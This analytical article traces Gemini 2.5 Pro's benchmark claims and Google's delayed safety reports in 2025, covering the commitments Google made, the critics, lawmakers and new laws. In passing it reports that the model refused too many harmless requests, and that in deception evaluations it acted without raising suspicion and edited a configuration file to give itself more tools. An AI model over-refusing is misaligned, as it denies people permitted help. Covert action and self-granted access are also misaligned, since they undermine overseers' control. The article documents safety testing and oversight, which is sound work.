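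These reactions came from one writer's readers and acquaintances in the first days after the launch, so they can't establish how often the model succeeds. They do show that its high scores didn't come only from training for tests.

Scale AI, which supplies training data and runs its own evaluations, tested the model more systematically. In the results Mowshowitz reproduced, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on Scale's leaderboards for Humanity's Last Exam and for a test that combines text and images. It tied for first on tool use and on conversations with many turns, and for third on a set of puzzles. The Humanity's Last Exam result independently supports Kavukcuoglu's claim about that benchmark.

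### The finished model in June

Gemini's lead in reasoning did not last through the spring. OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, in April. In May Google released a preview of an updated 2.5 Pro that scored slightly lower than the March version on three of the benchmarks Kavukcuoglu had highlighted: 83.0% on GPQA Diamond, 83.0% on AIME 2025 and 17.8% on Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI's o3 scored higher on all three. Google DeepMind published the preview's scores under the sentence "Gemini 2.5 Pro leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins", although the model no longer led on the tests most relevant to the argument about reasoning.

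The finished model, which the Gemini Team evaluated in its technical report in June, won back two of the three:

| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June | Best rival in the June comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 84.0% | 86.4% | o3, 83.3% |
| AIME 2025, one attempt | 86.7% | 88.0% | o4-mini, 92.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 18.8% | 21.6% | o3, 20.3% |
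| SWE-bench Verified | 63.8%, custom setup | 59.6% on one attempt, 67.2% with several | Claude 4 Sonnet, 72.7% on one attempt, 80.2% with several |

On AIME, o3 also scored higher than Gemini, at 88.9%. Google DeepMind's product page for the finished model lists AIME scores of 90.0% for Claude 4 Opus and 93.3% for Grok 3, both with multiple attempts, so the condition from March still affected the comparison.

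The SWE-bench scores need the most careful reading. In June, allowing several attempts and choosing among them added 7.6 points to Gemini's score, more than the 6.5 points by which it had trailed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March. Gemini's March score lies between its two June scores, but without details of the earlier setup we can't tell whether the model had become better or worse at the task. The Gemini Team warns that companies use different software and infrastructure for this benchmark, so their scores "aren't directly comparable". The text of Kavukcuoglu's post had no such warning. Claude's lead in June is still fairly convincing because it is large and appears with one attempt as well as several.

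Google's choice of rivals also affects which model appears to lead. The Gemini Team reported in June that 2.5 Pro had the highest SimpleQA score, 54.0%, of the models it compared. That comparison did not include OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had scored 62.5% on the same test in March.

The June report also qualifies Kavukcuoglu's claims about long inputs. He promised "strong performance" with up to a million tokens and said a two-million-token limit was coming soon, but in June the limit was still one million. On MRCR-V2, which tests whether a model can pick out the right one of several similar items in a long text, 2.5 Pro scored 58.0% on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, the best result in the comparison. On inputs of a million tokens, it scored 16.4%. That was better than Gemini 1.5 Pro's 12.1%, consistent with Kavukcuoglu's claim of improvement over earlier generations, but worse than the 21.0%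 of the cheaper 2.5 Flash.

His clearest success was on Humanity's Last Exam, where Gemini led in both March and June, though by only 1.3 points in June. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the exam, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

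## The dispute over safety documentation, from March 2025 to now

When Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, it had published no safety test results for the model. Critics accused the company of breaking promises to governments. Google denied this and released the missing documents in stages over the next twelve weeks.

### Safety in the three posts

In their December 2024 post, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu included a section on safety. They described risk assessments, work with outside experts, and reviews by the Responsibility and Safety Committee, an internal group. They also described using Gemini 2.0 to assist with red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The model could now generate new tests, along with training data to fix the weaknesses they revealed. The section also covered Mariner's safeguards and privacy controls for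 Astra. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu ended the post by saying they looked forward to exploring new possibilities safely "as we build towards AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human abilities at most tasks).

Kavukcuoglu's February post had two paragraphs on safety. The first described reinforcement learning in which Gemini critiqued its own responses, and Google said this improved how the model handled sensitive prompts. The second described automated red teaming, including tests for prompt injection.

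In his March announcement, Kavukcuoglu did not mention safety or risk. He closed by inviting feedback so that Google could keep improving Gemini's abilities "at a rapid pace".

This difference may mean little, since a post about agents that click and buy things was likely to say more about safety. The December section also described procedures but gave no results. Dataconomy reported that Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, complained in April 2025 that Google had last published dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model announced in February 2024. Google had therefore launched Gemini 2.0 without such results too, and the post's long safety section drew attention away from their absence, whether or not anyone intended that.

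### What Google had promised

The critics relied on three sets of voluntary commitments:

- At the White House in July 2023, Google promised to publish reports on significant new public models that were "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The reports were to cover safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing.
- In October 2023 it committed to a G7 code of conduct under which developers publicly report their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.
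- In Seoul in May 2024 it made similar promises about reporting. It also undertook to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to explain how outsiders, such as governments, took part in the assessment. (Both TIME and Fortune later misdated this summit to February 2024.)

Within days of the release, Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, argued that Google had broken its promise. Kavukcuoglu had called the model "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks", which the newsletter took as evidence that the White House pledge clearly applied. This isn't conclusive, because the pledge concerned models that were more powerful overall, and this one trailed a rival on coding. But it would be hard for Google to argue that a model it advertises as the leader falls short of the frontier. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, also thought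 the pledge would almost certainly cover the model.

The critics' case is weaker on timing. None of the reporting promises they quoted includes a deadline, so on a literal reading Google could keep them by publishing in June. But that reading defeats much of the promises' purpose. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons. Without a report, nobody outside Google could tell whether Gemini, if it was better than those models, was also more dangerous in this respect, or even confirm that Google had checked.

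Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later. She blamed competitive pressure and said standards were slipping across the industry. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, said that if companies couldn't meet even basic voluntary commitments, they were releasing models too quickly and lawmakers would have to set enforceable rules. Mowshowitz, who had been enthusiastic about the model itself, suspected incompetence rather than concealment.

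Other companies had done much the same. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Critics also said Meta's model card for Llama 4 gave too little detail. This doesn't excuse any of the companies, but it makes Wachter's explanation more plausible, since separate companies were falling short at the same time.

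### Google's defense

Google first argued that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, said on 3 April that Google used such releases to put a model out in a limited way and collect feedback, and that it would publish a model card when the model was ready for full release. TIME noted that the release was not very limited, since days earlier Google had given the model to all free users of Gemini, hundreds of millions of people, saying it wanted the model in more hands "asap".

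Google also said it had tested the model before release. In a statement it first gave Fortune on 2 April, it mentioned development evaluations and assurance evaluations. Staff outside the development team carry out the assurance evaluations, using prompts they keep from the developers, to inform the decision on whether to release a model. Google did not mention tests for dangerous capabilities, which the critics most wanted to see.

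Later in April, a Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had broken its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The company said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this might leave out versions adapted for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original.

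### The model card and its revisions

Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The card has seven numbered pages and a cover, though Fortune counted six pages and TIME eight. Much of it covers benchmarks, training data and hardware. The main safety limitations it lists are that the model refuses too many harmless requests and can sound "preachy" when it does.

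Bankston called the documentation "meager". He suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests or had adopted a policy of withholding the results until full release. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said the information was too sparse and too late to verify that Google was keeping its commitments. Dataconomy also relayed an incorrect complaint that the card did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's rules for detecting when a model is becoming capable of severe harm. The card lists evaluations under the framework but gives no results from them, and it describes a report on dangerous capabilities as "coming soon".

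That report arrived on 28 April, when Google expanded the card to 17 pages. It revised the card again on 9 May to cover an updated model. The May revision also contains new figures for the March model, which show how little a reader could have learned from the original ones:

| Change from Gemini 1.5 Pro, same March model | April card | May card |
|---|---|---|
| Safety violations, text | −3.6% | −7.0% |
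| Safety violations, several languages | −2.1% | −2.14% |
| Safety violations, images | −4.2% | −0.8% |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7% | +5.7% |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +12.6% | +4.3% |

For violations, a decrease is an improvement. Google attributed the changes to better automated evaluations and warned readers not to compare the new numbers with those in earlier cards. The explanation is reasonable, but the reported improvement in following instructions shrank by two thirds even though the model had not changed.

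The wording also changed, which bears on Bankston's first explanation. In April, Google listed the Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among activities "held prior to release". In May, it dropped the words "prior to release" and moved the framework to a separate section, where it wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach the framework's danger thresholds. This may be only an editorial change. But neither version gives dates for the tests, and the later one suggests that Google may have relied partly on results from the previous model when it released this one. Google's statement that it tested the model before release is credible for ordinary safety testing but unproven for tests of dangerous capabilities.

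Google published the full technical report on 17 June, 84 days after the launch. It did so on the day it declared the model finished, as it had said it would. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, wrongly places publication in late June, months after the release of the full version.

### What the dangerous-capability tests found

The framework sets Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Google sets a lower alert threshold for each level as an early warning. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. This assumes abilities grow fairly smoothly, so a model should trigger the alert before it becomes dangerous.

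The Gemini Team reported in June that 2.5 Pro had reached none of the critical levels but had passed the alert threshold for "Cyber Uplift Level 1". A model reaches that level if it can help attackers cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by at least 90%.

The evidence came from 48 exercises in which the model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The hard ones are at the level of an experienced security professional. Google published results for three versions of the model:

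| Version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Easy, solved of 8 | Medium, solved of 28 | Hard, solved of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| May | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| June | 7 | 14 | 6 |

In the June report, an exercise counted as solved if any one of 30 to 50 attempts succeeded. This suits a safety test because a real attacker can also keep trying, though it would be generous in a comparison of products. 2.5 Pro solved only one of the 13 hardest exercises in a separate set that tests whether a model could carry out attacks unaided.

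The March version had already passed the cyber alert threshold. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards, as the framework is meant to ensure. But the public had been using the model for over a month before Google disclosed the result.

The tests produced no alerts in the other three areas. Experts who reviewed the model's answers on biological, radiological and nuclear topics found them detailed and sometimes potentially actionable, but the model did not consistently get a user past the key bottlenecks in making a weapon. This partly answers Transformer's question from March. In tests of deceptive behavior, the model solved two of five challenges that required acting without raising suspicion, and two of 11 that required it to understand and use its own situation. One of these required it to give itself access to more tools by editing a configuration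 file.

The result on AI research is harder to interpret. Google gave the model five tasks that take a human specialist several hours, such as making a training program run faster. The model's best attempts scored between 50% and 125% of the best human-written solutions, but it did not trigger the alert. Google had set the alert threshold above human performance because the tasks are short and need little background knowledge, which should make them unusually easy for AI. The reasoning is sound, but the result depends heavily on where Google sets the threshold, and the report gives no figure for it.

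By Google's own measures, the March release was not dangerous in the ways the company tested. That is reassuring about the model but does little to answer the complaint about disclosure, because users in March could not know what the results would be. Google also chose the tests, set the thresholds and judged the outcome. The most widely quoted result, six of 12 hard exercises, comes from a version that did not exist in March.

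### The lawmakers' letter

Outside testers might have supplied an independent check, and Google's silence about them became the center of the next complaint. On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a "troubling breach of trust" in an open letter organized by the UK branch of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford. The published page, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), now lists 63. They made three demands:

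1. Google should treat any model that the public can use as deployed, whatever label it carries.
2. It should publish a timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models.
3. For each release, it should name the government agencies and other outside groups that tested the model, and say when they did so.

The third demand had the firmest basis. In Seoul, Google had promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders were involved. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* reports that Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions in April about government testing, that the first model card did not mention external testing, and that the version of 28 April referred to third-party testers without naming them. Google can point to the lack of a deadline to defend its record on the promise to publish reports, but that defense is difficult to make here because Google declined to answer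 when journalists asked.

In reply to the letter, Google said that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models. When TIME pressed for details, Google named three of the other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March. Google's first reply did not make clear that the institute had no chance to find problems before the public got the model.

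This is consistent with the technical report, in which the Gemini Team writes that the outside groups mainly tested the version Google released on 6 May and did not test the finished one. Since the April card already mentions external testers, some may have had an earlier version. Those who tested the May version could choose their own methods, and their findings broadly agreed with Google's. For instance, they found the model's instructions on chemical and biological weapons too general to help an attacker.

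Joseph Miller, PauseAI's UK director, told TIME that his group had focused on Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London. By then xAI was a clearer offender, since it had released Grok 4 in July and still had not published a safety report. Miller concluded that voluntary commitments were "just not working".

### Later launches and the new laws

Google was already more cautious with some releases. In May 2025, it said it would take extra time for frontier safety evaluations before releasing Deep Think more widely.

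The launch of Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 differed clearly from the one in March. Google published the model card that day and a separate report on the Frontier Safety Framework tests that month. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu put safety back into the launch post, writing that the model had undergone Google's most comprehensive safety evaluations so far and that the UK institute had received early access. They also named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the independent assessors. This covered much of the lawmakers' third demand, although the post did not give test dates.

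Less than two months after the Gemini 3 launch, California began requiring developers to publish documentation when they release new frontier models. The issue of Transformer that criticized Google in March 2025 also reported that the state bill, SB 53, had cleared a committee. It became law that September and took effect in January 2026, before Google released Gemini 4 Neon that November. By the time it deploys a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, give their results, and describe how far outside evaluators were involved.

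SB 53 addresses the "experimental" defense almost directly. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could try to claim this exception for an experimental release, but that would be hard to argue for a model offered to hundreds of millions of people. However, the law doesn't require developers to name their outside evaluators, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for Google.

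New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Kavukcuoglu now runs Gemini development, so his teams will have to meet these requirements.
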